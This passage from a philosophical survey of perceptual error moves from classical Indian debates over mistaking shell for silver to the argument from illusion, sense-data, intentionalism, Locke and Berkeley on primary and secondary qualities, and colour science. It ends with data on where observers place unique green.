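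*Indian Logic Part 02* (Shah, 1995) sets out the Prābhākara case as Jayanta presents it. The Prābhākaras argued that nothing could cause a false cognition. Sound eyes produce a cognition of what is there. Defective eyes may fail to do so, but they cannot produce a cognition of something else, just as a spoiled rice seed may fail to sprout but will not grow into barley. So "this is silver" must be two cognitions that the person fails to tell apart, rather than a single false one. The first is a perception of a shiny *this*, and the second is a memory of silver prompted by the shine. As evidence that the silver is only remembered, the Prābhākaras pointed out that people make the mistake only if they have come across silver before and are looking at something that resembles it.

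The person does not recognise the memory as a memory, and so fails to notice that one thing was seen and the other recalled. Each cognition is correct as far as it goes, and the only fault is the failure to distinguish them. According to *Nyaya And Jaina Epistemology*, when the person later recognises the shell, they overturn neither cognition and only notice a distinction they had missed. Error is then a kind of ignorance, as it was for Spinoza on Royce's reading, and the theory faces the same objection.

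Nyāya philosophers held that there is just one cognition, in which the shell appears as silver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) describes an influential account of how this happens, given by the fourteenth-century philosopher Gaṅgeśa. Earlier encounters with silver leave a disposition in the mind, and when the shell arouses it, the property of being silver is fused into the present experience. Paul's *Akhyātivāda* explains that Nyāya treats this as an extraordinary kind of perception, in which earlier knowledge takes the place of ordinary contact between a sense and its object. On this view, the person perceives real silver, known from somewhere else, and only its combination with the shell is unreal.

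Gaṅgeśa's account of illusion is close to Russell's account of Othello's false belief, except that the false combination occurs in the experience itself. Gaṅgeśa reserved the word "perception", in its strict sense, for successful cases, so perception never errs and illusion only resembles it.

The Prābhākaras objected that a cognition is of whatever appears in it, so if silver appears, the cognition is of silver and not of the nearby shell. Nor does it help that the silver exists elsewhere, since it does not exist where the person seems to see it. This objection denies that a cognition's target can differ from its content. Nyāya has a good answer, which is that target and content have different causes. On Gaṅgeśa's account, contact between the eye and the shell makes the cognition about the shell, while the memory disposition supplies the property of being silver. The person is therefore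 wrong about the shell, much as Peirce's speaker can point at a car and be wrong about its make.

Jayanta replied to the argument about the seed that a spoiled grain of rice may not grow into a plant but can still make a cake, so a defective cause can have an effect of its own. Shah thinks both sides had too simple a picture of successful perception. Even someone who correctly sees silver as silver has to draw on memory to identify it, so the use of memory cannot distinguish error from true perception.

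#### Why the person reaches

Each side also had to explain why the person reaches for the shell. According to Paul, the Prābhākaras held that failing to tell the two cognitions apart causes a "fruitless inclination". They place the fault in what the person says and does, and regard the cognitions as valid. Jayanta's Prābhākara adds that if the person comes away with no silver, this shows only that the activity was fruitless and does not change the cognition.

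Naiyāyikas (members of the Nyāya school) replied that people act on what they take to be so, and not on a failure to notice something. Suppose that someone looks at a shell while remembering a silver bracelet at home, and gives no thought to how the two are related. This person notices no difference between them, but does not reach for the shell. To reach for it, they would have to take *this* to be silver, which is the single false cognition that the Prābhākaras deny. Wittgenstein raised the same problem for Russell, since two items side by side, "this" and "silver", do not amount to the thought that this *is* silver.

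The Prābhākaras can answer that the bracelet is a different case, because the person knows that it is only remembered, whereas the silver has lost every sign of belonging to the past. This is plausible, since, as we saw, people do sometimes fail to recognise the origin of what they remember or imagine. Perhaps a mind acts on whatever it is aware of unless something marks it as past. But such a person would be treating remembered silver as if it lay in front of them, which sounds like the error that Nyāya describes. Some Prābhākaras apparently agreed. Shah reports that Jayanta's speaker scolds colleagues who let the two cognitions end in a single thought that this is silver, because that would concede the case to Nyāya.

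The Prābhākaras also held that every cognition reveals itself, which created a further difficulty for them. In *History of Indian Philosophy*, Dasgupta records the objection that if people are aware of a memory as a memory and of a percept as a percept, they should realise that the two are different.

Other illusions were also hard for the theory to explain. The Prābhākara in Jayanta's account explained dreams as unrecognised memories, and Jayanta replied that people dream of things they have never experienced, such as their own beheading. To explain why a person with an eye disease sees two moons, the Prābhākara said that the eye misses the moon's oneness and sees the twoness of its own rays. He also said that when sugar tastes bitter during an illness, the tongue is tasting its own bile. Epicurus likewise kept impressions true by finding something closer to the perceiver for them to be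 true of. This method works fairly well for the bile, but Jayanta pointed out that nobody can perceive the rays of an eye.

Nyāya's own theory requires the person to have met silver before. Vātsyāyana, an early Nyāya commentator, argued that nobody could mistake a tree trunk for a man without ever having perceived a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy* discusses a counterexample by Joel Feldman, in which someone who has met snakes only in dreams takes a rope for a snake. Naiyāyikas can answer that imagination only recombines properties of real things, so the dream snake must be made of such properties. That protects their general view, but it means that a person can mistake one thing for another without having met the other thing as a whole.

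#### Buddhist and Advaita answers

The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga, who lived around 500, came closest to the strategy of Epicurus and Kant. He held that perception is free of concepts. According to the same encyclopedia article, someone who has never smelt garlic can smell *it* but cannot smell it *as garlic*. The mind adds the concept without the person noticing. But calling a shell a shell adds a concept to what was perceived just as much as calling it silver does, so Buddhists needed a second distinction to separate correct identifications from errors. Kataoka explains that they regarded an ordinary cognition of a pot as true for everyday purposes but not ultimately, whereas the cognition of a shell as silver is false even for everyday purposes.

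The schools also disagreed about what the silver is. The table gives the main answers, with an objection that a rival raised against each.

| Theory | What the silver is | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prābhākara Mīmāṃsā | Silver remembered from before, which the person does not recognise as a memory | Seeing one thing and remembering another does not explain why anyone reaches |
| Nyāya, and the Bhāṭṭa branch of Mīmāṃsā | Real silver known from elsewhere, as which the shell appears | The silver does not exist where the person sees it |
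| Yogācāra Buddhism | A state of the mind that appears to be outside it | The person should then think "I am silver", not "this is silver" |
| A second Buddhist view | Something non-existent that appears to exist | What does not exist cannot explain why shells, and not just anything, look like silver |
| Advaita Vedānta | Temporary silver, neither real nor unreal, which ignorance produces and which lasts as long as the illusion | If silver really comes into being, the person perceives it correctly |

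Chateerjee, in *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge*, attributes to the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism the view that the silver does not exist. Kataoka doubts this and thinks that Jayanta, at least, had only Yogācāra philosophers in mind.

Advaita, a school that regards the everyday world as a product of ignorance, can easily explain why the person reaches for silver, because on its view some silver is there. Advaitins might avoid the objection in the table by calling this silver otherworldly. But Chateerjee gives the Nyāya reply that nobody who saw it as otherworldly would try to pick it up. If the person instead mistakes otherworldly silver for ordinary silver, then something appears as what it is not, which is how Nyāya explains error.

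### Lines that go on looking unequal

In 1889 Franz Müller-Lyer, a German psychiatrist, published a drawing of two lines that are the same length but look different. One line has fins at its ends that fold back over it like arrowheads. The other has fins that splay outwards, and it looks longer. It still looks longer to people who have measured both lines and know they are equal.

Philosophers have used the drawing to show that how things look does not depend on what the perceiver believes. Gareth Evans (1982), in *The Varieties of Reference*, called perceptual states belief-independent for this reason. Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, argued that the processes behind vision have little access to what the person knows. The drawing is a problem for the view that perceiving is simply acquiring beliefs. David Armstrong, who held such a view, replied that people who know the trick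 are still inclined to believe that the lines differ in length, but resist the inclination because they know better. But someone who has seen the drawing a hundred times may feel no such inclination, even though the lines still look unequal.

Gaṅgeśa had used illusions of the same kind against the Prābhākaras. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his examples is a person with hepatitis who sees a wall as yellow while knowing that it is white. If the illusion were only a failure to tell one cognition from another, it should end when the person realises what is going on, but it does not. Gaṅgeśa thought that in such a case people can practically observe, in their own experience, one thing appearing as something it is not.

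Epicurus, Descartes and Kant all distinguished how things look from what people judge, so they can accept that appearance is independent of belief. They have more difficulty explaining why the look of the lines seems to conflict with what the person knows. Two things conflict only if they cannot both be right, and an appearance that makes no claim cannot be right or wrong.

Epicurus offers the least explanation here. Air does not wear down one line's image more than the other's between the page and the eye, so the two images should arrive equally long. Something in the perceiver must make the lines look unequal. If the visual system does this, it alters what it receives and is not like the camera that Long and Sedley described. If opinion does it, the lines' apparent lengths should change when the perceiver's opinion changes.

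Descartes could explain the illusion by drawing on his replies to the sixth set of objections to the *Meditations*. There he says that people have judged the size, shape and distance of things since childhood, and do it so quickly that they mistake these judgements for sensations. Perhaps such a judgement makes one line look longer. But the person cannot withhold it, even after careful measurement, and in the Fourth Meditation error is our own fault because we can withhold assent. The person would also be judging both that the lines are equal and that they are not, yet nobody thinks it irrational to see the illusion after measuring. A "judgement" that people cannot help, do not notice and do not endorse seems very much like a perceptual experience with false content.

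Travis's better reply is to deny that there is a conflict. The lines look the way unequal lines usually look, and people who know the trick know that this time the lines are equal despite that look. Similarly, a burglar may see a car in the drive and know that the family is away. He still sees the car, and a car in the drive is still usually a sign that someone is home.

This shows that the illusion does not prove by itself that experiences have false contents. But Travis still has to say what the lines' looking unequal consists in, since they do not resemble unequal lines in measured length. If the resemblance lies in how they affect human vision, the explanation seems to depend on a state of the perceiver after all, and representationalists will ask why that state does not count as representing the lines as unequal. Others, such as Bill Brewer, have looked for the resemblance in the lines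 themselves.

### Animals that are fooled

A duck flies down to join a wooden decoy. It seems to have made a mistake, but it is not clear that ducks make judgements. If they don't, and only judgements can be false, the duck has got nothing wrong.

Descartes would have accepted that animals cannot be in error, because he thought they have no minds. On his view, a fooled duck is no more in error than a clock that shows the wrong time. Kant allowed that animals have sensory representations but denied that they judge. Few people now find Descartes's view of animals believable, and some animals seem to be subject to the same illusions as people. Nakamura, Fujita and colleagues (2006) trained pigeons to sort lines into long and short by pecking, and found that Müller-Lyer fins biased the birds' answers in the same direction as people's. It would be odd to explain the human illusion by a habit of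 judgement and the pigeon's in an entirely different way.

Whether an animal has been fooled seems to depend on what it took the thing to be, which is what Naiyāyikas said about the person who reaches for the shell. One could instead follow the Prābhākaras and say that only the duck's behaviour goes wrong, because it flies to the decoy and gets nothing. But an animal's behaviour can also fail when it has not been fooled, as when a hawk sees a mouse clearly, dives and misses. A hawk that dives at a toy mouse may hit exactly what it was aiming at and still have been fooled.

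The better reply is to allow that animals judge, in an undemanding sense. A duck does not need words or a theory of ducks to expect another duck on the pond, and when it sees a decoy, that expectation is false. Travis could add that the decoy has the look of a duck, and that responding to this look usually serves the bird well. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the strategy claims. Judgement no longer requires a will that could have withheld assent, as Descartes thought, or concepts, as Kant thought. If judgement is that simple, it is hard to say why a visual system that registers two equal lines as unequal has not made a judgement.

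## The argument from illusion and the theories built to answer it

In *Scientific Thought*, the English philosopher C. D. Broad (1923) observed that a penny looked elliptical to him from the side even though he knew it was round. He concluded that a thing's looking elliptical is a distinctive kind of experience, which needs its own analysis. If he is right, the look of a thing is not a judgement, even a simple one.

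Many philosophers of his time based their analysis on the argument from illusion. It starts from cases like the penny and the yellow-looking wall, and its conclusion is that nobody is ever directly aware of a penny or a wall.

### The argument step by step

In this debate, someone is directly aware of a thing if they are aware of it, but not by being aware of something else. French and Walters (2018), in *The Invalidity of the Argument from Illusion*, set out the standard version of the argument, drawing on Howard Robinson and A. D. Smith. For the wall, it runs as follows:

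1. The wall looks yellow to the visitor, although it is white.
2. When something looks yellow to someone, that person is directly aware of something that is yellow.
3. So the visitor is not directly aware of the wall.
4. Illusions and veridical experiences are so continuous with each other that the same account must apply to both.
5. So someone who sees the wall in daylight, when it looks white, is not directly aware of it either.
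6. If people are ever directly aware of ordinary things, it is in veridical or illusory experience.
7. So people are never directly aware of ordinary things.

Step 2 applies a rule that Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. If there appears to someone to be a thing with a sensible quality, such as a colour or shape, then that person is aware of something that really has that quality. Step 3 is supposed to follow by Leibniz's law, the rule that one thing cannot both have and lack a property. The visitor is aware of something yellow, and the wall is not yellow, so the yellow thing is not the wall.

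The remaining steps extend this result from illusions to veridical experience. To see why step 4 is attractive, suppose the lamp has a dimmer and someone slowly turns it up. The wall looks white, then cream, then yellow, and the experience never seems to change in kind. A. J. Ayer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that veridical and illusory experiences "shade into one another" and differ only in degree.

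### Why accept the Phenomenal Principle?

Broad defended the principle as an explanation of why things look as they do. He found it hard to understand why the penny should look elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical was before his mind. Likewise, if the visitor is aware of something yellow, that explains why the wall looks yellow rather than blue.

Broad added the example of a straight stick that looks bent because it is half in water. He thought people can easily have false beliefs about Julius Caesar or the North Pole because they know such things only indirectly. But the stick is in plain view, and he could not understand how people could seem to *see* a bend in it if nothing bent was present to their minds.

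Broad did not think this was conclusive. He mentioned a rival, the "multiple relation theory", in which appearing is a relation between an object, a mind and a quality. The wall, the visitor and the colour yellow would then be three terms of one relation, as in Russell's theory of Othello's belief, and nothing yellow would have to be present. Broad said this theory might well be true but set it aside for the rest of the book. The theory has an obvious difficulty with hallucination, where there is no object to stand in the relation.

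H. H. Price, who taught at Oxford, was more confident. In *Perception* (1932), he wrote that when he saw a tomato he could doubt much, but "that something is red and round then and there I cannot doubt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* identifies the claim's main weakness, which is that perhaps he could be certain only that the tomato *looked* red.

Price replied that "it looks red" means either that the tomato presents a red sense-datum (his term for what is given to someone in sensing), in which case something red is present after all, or something like "I am inclined to think that it is red", which does not describe the experience. But he did not show that these are the only things it can mean. Broad's argument is better because it does not rely on the principle being obvious. Its strength depends on whether anyone has a better explanation of why the wall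 looks yellow.

### The missing premise

Even someone who accepts the Phenomenal Principle can reject the argument, because step 3 does not follow from the first two steps. French and Walters point out that those steps show that the visitor is directly aware of something yellow that is not the wall, but leave open whether the visitor is also directly aware of the wall. People are often aware of several things at once, such as the grass, a lake and the sky.

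The argument therefore needs another premise, which is that if someone suffering an illusion is directly aware of a sense-datum distinct from the ordinary object, they are not also directly aware of the object. French and Walters call this the Exclusion Assumption. It would make the first stage of the argument valid, but it is not obviously true. Someone who looks at a white wall through yellow film sees both the film, which is yellow, and the wall. Perhaps the visitor sees the wall through a yellow sense-datum in the same way.

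Smith had objected to this idea that what the visitor seems to see is opaque as well as yellow, and nobody can see a wall through something opaque. French and Walters reply that the white wall behind the transparent film also seems yellow and opaque. The opaque yellow thing is the film and the wall together. Similarly, the visitor might be aware of a whole made up of the wall and a yellow element, and directly aware of the wall as part of it.

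French and Walters use this account, which they do not believe, to show that the Exclusion Assumption needs a defence. A compound of plaster and sense-datum is a strange object, but people who already believe in yellow sense-data cannot easily reject it for being strange.

Another repair would strengthen the Phenomenal Principle so that people are directly aware of a thing with a given sensible quality only if something appears to them to have that quality. The visitor then could not be directly aware of a white wall, because nothing looks white to the visitor. But this rule also implies, implausibly, that nobody can be directly aware of a square object when something in front of it hides its shape.

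French and Walters also doubt that the argument can be extended from illusions to veridical experience. If someone switches on the lamp while looking at the wall, it would be odd to say that they stop seeing the wall. A believer in sense-data could hold that the lamp adds a yellow element to what they see, and that in daylight the wall's own whiteness explains why it looks white. Broad called a similar view "the most desperate special pleading", because of the continuity between normal and abnormal cases. But this continuity is weak evidence, since white also shades into yellow by steps too small to notice, and they are still different colours.

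### The argument from hallucination

Crane thinks that hallucination raises a deeper problem than illusion does. The argument from hallucination is shorter:

1. Someone who hallucinates a snow-covered churchyard is not directly aware of any ordinary object.
2. The same account must apply to this experience as to a veridical experience of a churchyard that seems exactly like it.
3. So someone who sees a real churchyard is not directly aware of it.

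The first premise follows from how philosophers define hallucination. It does not depend on the Phenomenal Principle or the Exclusion Assumption, so objections to those do not affect this argument.

The argument depends more on its second premise, which rests on the common-kind claim that veridical, illusory and hallucinatory experiences are fundamentally the same and differ only in matters outside the experience, such as what caused it. The claim is fairly easy to accept for illusions, because the visitor and someone who sees the wall in daylight both seem to be in contact with the wall. It is harder to accept for hallucinations, since a person who sees a churchyard seems to be in contact with something that the hallucinator is not. The support for the common-kind claim is that the person having the experience could not tell which kind it was. Disjunctivists deny that this makes the experiences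 fundamentally alike, and Logue (2025), in *What it's like to perceive*, argues that the argument begs the question against naive realists.

French and Walters suggest another way to resist the argument. The two experiences might be alike in that both are relations to *something*, even though that thing is the churchyard in only one case. To rule this out, the argument needs a strong version of the common-kind claim, that experiences of the same kind must also have the same kind of object.

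Byrne and Green (2025), in *Whither Naïve Realism?*, argue that illusions provide the best test for deciding between naive realism and representationalism, whereas Crane considers hallucination the more important case.

Both arguments conclude only that people are not directly aware of ordinary things. To establish what people are aware of instead, Lee's *A Theory of Sense-Data* adds the premise that every perceptual experience presents some concrete particular thing. In a hallucination, this thing cannot be an ordinary object. If veridical experience is of the same kind as hallucination, it must present the same sort of thing, which Lee concludes is a sense-datum.

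### How sense-data explain error

A sense-datum is what a person is immediately aware of in an experience, and it really has the qualities that appear to them. Russell and G. E. Moore made the term prominent early in the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), most early advocates thought sense-data existed independently of the mind and were perhaps neither mental nor physical. Later philosophers usually took them to be mental. If mental sense-data also put people in touch with things outside the mind, the theory is a form of representative realism.

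On this theory, the visitor in the lamplit room is directly aware of a yellow sense-datum, which is an appearance of the white wall. Broad described this solution as a way to "change the subject", because the yellow thing is the sense-datum and not the wall. The visitor's mistake is to judge that the wall is yellow. The person who screwed in the yellow bulb is aware of a similar sense-datum but does not make that judgement. A hallucinated churchyard is a sense-datum, or a group of them, that is not an appearance of any real churchyard.

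The sense-datum theory works only if a sense-datum can't appear to have a colour or shape that it lacks. If it could, we would need a second sense-datum to explain how the first one appeared, and so on without end. Broad allowed that people can overlook details of their sense-data. Someone who looks at a penny from almost directly above may think that their sense-datum is perfectly round when it is very slightly elliptical. He thought such oversights were harmless to the theory because the person misses a detail that is there rather than seeing one that isn't.

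Sense-data explain the Müller-Lyer illusion better than Epicurus's images do. They can depend on the perceiver, so two equal lines can have unequal sense-data. Broad gave the example of a line drawing that looks like a staircase and then suddenly like an overhanging cornice. He thought the sense-datum itself changed, often because the viewer had started thinking of the other figure.

Broad denied that people have to notice their sense-data and work out from them what is outside. He compared perceiving to reading. Readers take in the meaning of a page and seldom notice the print, although they would have understood something different if the print had been different.

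### What they cost

The yellow sense-datum explains why the wall looks yellow, but not why the visitor's mistake is about *the wall*. Broad said only that a sense-datum is related to its object in some specially intimate way. Price called the relation "belonging" and criticised a theory that a sense-datum belongs to whatever causes it. On that theory, the yellow sense-datum would also belong to the lamp, which helps to cause it, but the visitor has made no mistake about the lamp. The same problem arises for Royce's prisoner and the lantern that projected his pictures.

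Critics also complain that sense-data form a veil between people and the world. Defenders answer that sense-data are a means of perceiving things, just as words are a means of talking about them, and that neither cuts people off from the world. The comparison is limited, because people can learn what "wall" stands for by seeing walls as well as hearing the word, but on this theory they can inspect a wall only through more sense-data.

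Broad admitted that no inference from sense-data could establish that a physical world exists. The patterns among sense-data fit the belief in such a world well, but they can make that belief probable only if it already has some probability, and he knew of no way to show that it does. He then recommended that philosophers "change the subject and talk about the weather". Russell tried to do without such an inference by defining physical objects in terms of sense-data. Grossmann's *The Fourth Way* is harsher about the whole effort, and suggests that since the conclusion of the argument is obviously false, Russell should have gone back and looked for the faulty premise.

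Sense-data are also hard to locate. When someone hallucinates a red tomato, there may be nothing red in the room, and a surgeon who opened the person's skull would not find a red, round thing there either. Pautz argues that if hallucinating a purple shape requires something that really is purple, that thing must be non-physical. This conflicts with the widespread view that everything is physical. Another problem is that a speckled hen can appear to have many speckles but no definite number of them. If a sense-datum is just as it appears, it must have speckles without having any particular number of them.

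These problems help explain why few philosophers now accept the theory. In a 2020 survey that Lee cites, fewer than 1 per cent of respondents accepted it and 5 per cent leaned towards it. Lee nevertheless thinks a revised version is defensible, in which sense-data are brain states as experienced by the person who has them. These states have qualities that correspond to red and yellow but are not literally red or yellow, so nobody should expect to find anything red inside the skull. The speckled hen is no longer a problem, because sense-data can be like a picture, which can leave the number of speckles open even though there are exact facts about where the paint is.

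This solves the problem of location by giving up the Phenomenal Principle as it stands, and with it Broad's simple explanation. If the visitor's sense-datum is not yellow, its colour can't be what makes the wall look yellow. Lee says sense-data represent outside things, as pictures do, but takes no position on what makes a sense-datum represent one thing rather than another.

### Sensing yellowly

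Adverbialists, such as C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm, tried to explain how things look without sense-data. They held that the visitor senses in a certain way, "yellowly", and is not aware of a yellow object, much as a person can dance gracefully without there being an object called a grace.

Frank Jackson objected that the adverbial theory does not capture which qualities belong together. On that theory, someone who sees a brown square and a green triangle senses brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly. Someone who sees a green square and a brown triangle senses in the same four ways, although the two experiences are different.

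Adverbialism also has trouble with error. Sensing yellowly is not, by itself, about the wall, so it can't get the wall wrong. An adverbialist might say that the sensing is about whatever causes it, but Panayot Butchvarov replied that carbon monoxide can cause a headache without the sufferer being conscious of carbon monoxide.

### Experience as representation

Intentionalism, also called representationalism, is the view that to have a perceptual experience is to represent the world as being some way. Intentionalists also reject the Phenomenal Principle, but they keep the idea that experience is about things. On their view, the visitor's experience can represent the white wall as yellow even if nothing yellow exists. Similarly, a person can falsely believe that there is an apple in the fridge without the belief being about some nonphysical apple.

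In Cummins's terms, the wall is the target, the content is that it is yellow, and the illusion is a mismatch between the two. Intentionalists can therefore explain how the experience is mistaken even when the person is not. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines believes they are equal, but their experience represents the lines as unequal. This is no more irrational than reading a false report and knowing it is false. Many intentionalists also hold that an experience can represent things the perceiver has no concepts for. If so, a pigeon's visual system can represent two lines as unequal even if pigeons have no concept of length.

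Broad asked why the wall should look yellow rather than some other colour. An intentionalist answers that the experience represents it as yellow. But a person who is told in a dark room that the wall is yellow also represents it as yellow, and nothing looks yellow to them. Broad's contrast between the stick and Julius Caesar was about this difference between seeing and merely thinking.

Some intentionalists reply that perceptual representation has a feel and other representation need not, and they take this as a basic fact. Others hold that experience also has qualities that do not represent anything. The first reply explains little, but sense-datum theorists also take something as basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* notes that they treat awareness of a sense-datum as a unique relation that cannot be analysed further.

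Intentionalists accept the common-kind claim, and say that a perception and a matching hallucination share their content. They therefore have to accept the conclusion of the argument from hallucination, at least in the sense that the churchyard is never a constituent of the experience. On their view, someone sees the churchyard when it causes, in the right way, an experience that represents it. The causing has to happen in the right way because a falling gravestone could hit a passer-by and cause a hallucination of a gravestone, without the passer-by seeing it. On this account there is no sense-datum between people and things, so people can still perceive the world directly in one good sense, but without the closer contact that naive realists want.

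Intentionalists must also say what a hallucination is about. Hallucinating a churchyard differs from hallucinating a cat, although neither the churchyard nor the cat exists. Some say that the hallucinator is aware of qualities that nothing present has, and others that the experience has an object that does not exist. Cummins avoids both answers by proposing that the target is the space in front of the perceiver.

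All of this assumes that the visitor's experience represents the wall as yellow. Sense-datum theorists could at least say that the yellow was really there. Intentionalists need to explain what gives a state of the brain or mind its content, and causal and functional theories of content attempt to do so. Such a theory must also explain why the visitor's experience is wrong. White walls under yellow lamps cause the same experience as yellow walls in daylight, so if the experience meant only "one or the other", it would be correct.

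## Primary and secondary qualities

The visitor mistook a white wall for a yellow one. Many philosophers and scientists since the seventeenth century have thought that people are mistaken even when the wall looks white in daylight, because no wall is white in the way that it looks. They held that perception is broadly right about the shape, size and motion of things, which philosophers call primary qualities. Colour, taste and felt warmth, on their view, are secondary qualities, which things have only as powers to affect perceivers. Nearly everyone would then be mistaken about colour all the time, because they take the colour they see to be in things just as it appears.

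A theory like this has to explain what everybody gets wrong. It also has to allow for a further error by the visitor, since people who see the wall in daylight seem to get something right that the visitor misses.

### From Galileo to Locke

Galileo wrote that tastes, odours and colours are mere names as far as objects are concerned, and that they "reside only in the consciousness". Byrne and Hilbert (2003) quote this passage in *Color realism and color science* and remark that many colour scientists still say much the same.

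The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) quotes a passage from Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) in which he accepts that people can call walls white but explains what they should mean by it. To perceive a colour in an object is to perceive something in it, of an unknown nature, that causes a vivid sensation. As in the *Meditations*, Descartes places the error in judgement, and here the mistake is to judge that this unknown something is just like the colour in the sensation.

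John Locke gave the distinction its best-known form in Book II, chapter viii of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls this chapter of about ten pages the most influential discussion of the subject in the history of philosophy. He also recalls J. L. Mackie's 1976 remark that philosophers widely believed whatever Locke had said about the distinction was wrong.

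Locke called whatever the mind perceives in itself an "idea", and a thing's power to produce an idea a "quality". His primary qualities are solidity, extension, shape, number, and motion or rest. A body keeps these whatever happens to it. If someone divides a grain of wheat until the parts are too small to see, each part still has some size and shape. Secondary qualities are only the object's powers to produce sensations, which it has because of the size, shape and motion of its tiny particles.

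Locke's central claim is that some ideas resemble qualities in objects and others do not. The idea of a round thing resembles the roundness in the thing, but nothing in a violet resembles the idea of blue. One of his examples is manna, a sugary plant resin that people took as a laxative. It can produce both an idea of sweetness and a pain in the stomach. Nobody thinks the pain is in the manna. Locke asked why anyone should think the sweetness is, since it too is an effect of the manna's particles on part of the body.

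Locke's most famous example is a bowl of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. He suggested that warmth in the hands is a motion of minute particles in the nerves. The water feels cold to a hand whose particles are moving faster than the water's, because it slows them down, and warm to a hand whose particles are moving more slowly, because it speeds them up. He added that shape never varies in this way, since a thing that feels like a globe to one hand never feels square to the other.

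Locke's example is a weak argument if it is meant to prove that felt warmth is not in the water. The water cannot be both hot and cold, but it could be lukewarm and feel wrong to both hands, just as a white wall can look yellow. But Locke introduced the example as something his distinction helps to explain. The motion of particles accounts for both sensations without assuming that anything in the water resembles the feeling of warmth. The strength of the example therefore depends on the physics, which has held up rather well for heat.

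Locke also explained why people make the mistake. When the sun whitens a piece of wax, we can see that the sun has no such whiteness, so we credit it only with a power to change the wax. When the sun warms our skin, we have the feeling but cannot compare it with the quality that caused it, and nothing in the feeling suggests moving particles. So we suppose that the feeling resembles something in the sun.

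For Locke, then, the universal error is to believe that ideas such as white resemble qualities in objects. This error need not make "snow is white" false, because snow does have the power to produce the idea of white. Locke's account also helps explain the visitor's mistake. The visitor thinks the wall has the power to look yellow in daylight, and it does not. But the wall does have the power to look yellow under a yellow lamp, and Locke does not say why daylight should be the test.

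### Berkeley's reply

The Irish idealist philosopher George Berkeley argued in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) and *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713) that Locke's reasoning applies equally to primary qualities. A thing looks larger as we approach it, and a mite's foot, which we can hardly see, must look a fair size to the mite. Berkeley also gave a visual version of Locke's bowl of water example. If someone looks at an object with one bare eye and with the other through a microscope, it may look small, smooth and round to the bare eye but large, uneven and angular to the other. If water feeling warm to one hand and cold to the other shows that warmth is only in the mind, then this difference in how the object looks should show the same about shape.

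Berkeley admitted that such arguments prove only that the senses do not tell us which colour or extension is an object's true one, not that objects have no colour or extension. To go further, he argued that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If he was right, not even the idea of roundness can resemble anything outside the mind.

The parallel holds as far as variation goes. Pennies look elliptical from an angle, and the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to nearly everyone. But people can check a shape without relying on how it looks. They can run a finger round the penny's edge, measure it in several directions, or roll it across a table. The results generally agree, and they show which of the penny's apparent shapes are misleading. The penny will also fit through a round hole whether or not anyone is watching.

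Someone who doubts the colour of a wall can change the light, move closer or ask a friend to look, but these are all ways of looking again. An instrument can measure the wall's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. People can use that measurement to identify the wall as yellow only if they have already found out which reflectances look yellow to them.

Berkeley would say that fingers and rulers only provide more ideas. He also thought that the shape we see and the shape we touch are different things that we learn to associate. Locke had made this easier to believe by agreeing with William Molyneux that a man born blind who gained his sight could not tell a cube from a globe just by looking. Berkeley's view is a serious objection to the claim that ideas resemble things, but it does not remove the difference between shape and colour, because even a world made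 of ideas would contain several independent tests of shape and only one of colour.

The question also arises for non-idealists. *The Fourth Way* raises it against Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher who rejected Locke's theory of ideas but kept his distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Reid thought the senses give us a distinct notion of squareness, but only an obscure notion of colour as the unknown cause of a sensation. *The Fourth Way* replies that one could equally call squareness the unknown cause of the sensation of square, and that only physics gives us a reason to privilege shape over colour. It would be fairer to Reid to include the evidence from touch and measurement, though physics does play a large part. Holt later resisted the distinction by treating secondary qualities as densities in things.

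### Different lights that look the same

Modern colour science gives another reason to doubt that colours are in things just as we see them. Daylight vision relies on three types of light-sensitive cell, called cones, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum. *Sex and vision II* explains that a cone can signal only how fast it is absorbing light. Once it has absorbed a photon, all information about the photon's wavelength is lost. For each type of cone, the response depends on a single total:

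R = ∫ P(λ) S(λ) dλ

Here P(λ) is the power of the light at wavelength λ, and S(λ) is that type of cone's sensitivity at that wavelength. The eye reduces the spectrum of a light to three such totals. Metamers are lights that have different spectra but produce the same three totals, so they look the same. A screen can therefore show a convincing yellow by mixing red and green light, with hardly any light from the yellow part of the spectrum.

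Surfaces can be metamers too. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on the lighting and the surface's reflectance, so two fabrics may match in a shop and differ outdoors. A match can also depend on the viewer. In *Evaluating the Influence of ipRGCs on Color Discrimination*, researchers prepared pairs of lights that should look identical to a standard observer, and found signs that individual differences in vision had affected two of the five participants' results.

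Byrne and Hilbert, who think colours are physical properties, identify each colour with a *type* of reflectance. If each colour were one exact reflectance, people would be wrong whenever they saw two metamers as having the same colour. On Byrne and Hilbert's view, the two surfaces do share a colour, just as a coin and a dinner plate share a shape.

Identifying colors with types of reflectance answers the charge of error, but reflectances of the same type can be very different, and Byrne and Hilbert concede that physicists would have no interest in grouping them together. The grouping is worth noticing only because of how human eyes respond. Byrne and Hilbert reply that the types are still real, and that rubies would have had their type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved.

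### Where is pure green?

Even if we accept that human vision picks out the colours, it differs from person to person, including among people who pass the standard tests for colour blindness. The clearest evidence concerns "unique" green, a green with no trace of blue or yellow. Experimenters show people light of a single wavelength and adjust the wavelength until the light looks unique green.

Each person's answers are very consistent. According to Allen (2010), in *Locating the Unique Hues*, they generally stay within 10 nanometres, in a visible spectrum about 300 nanometres wide. But different people give different answers. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reports the results of a 1968 experiment with 50 normal observers:

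| Wavelength that looked pure green | Observers |
|---|---|
| 490 nm | 5 |
| 500 nm | 11 |
| 503 nm | 15 |
| 507 nm | 12 |
| 513 nm | 5 |
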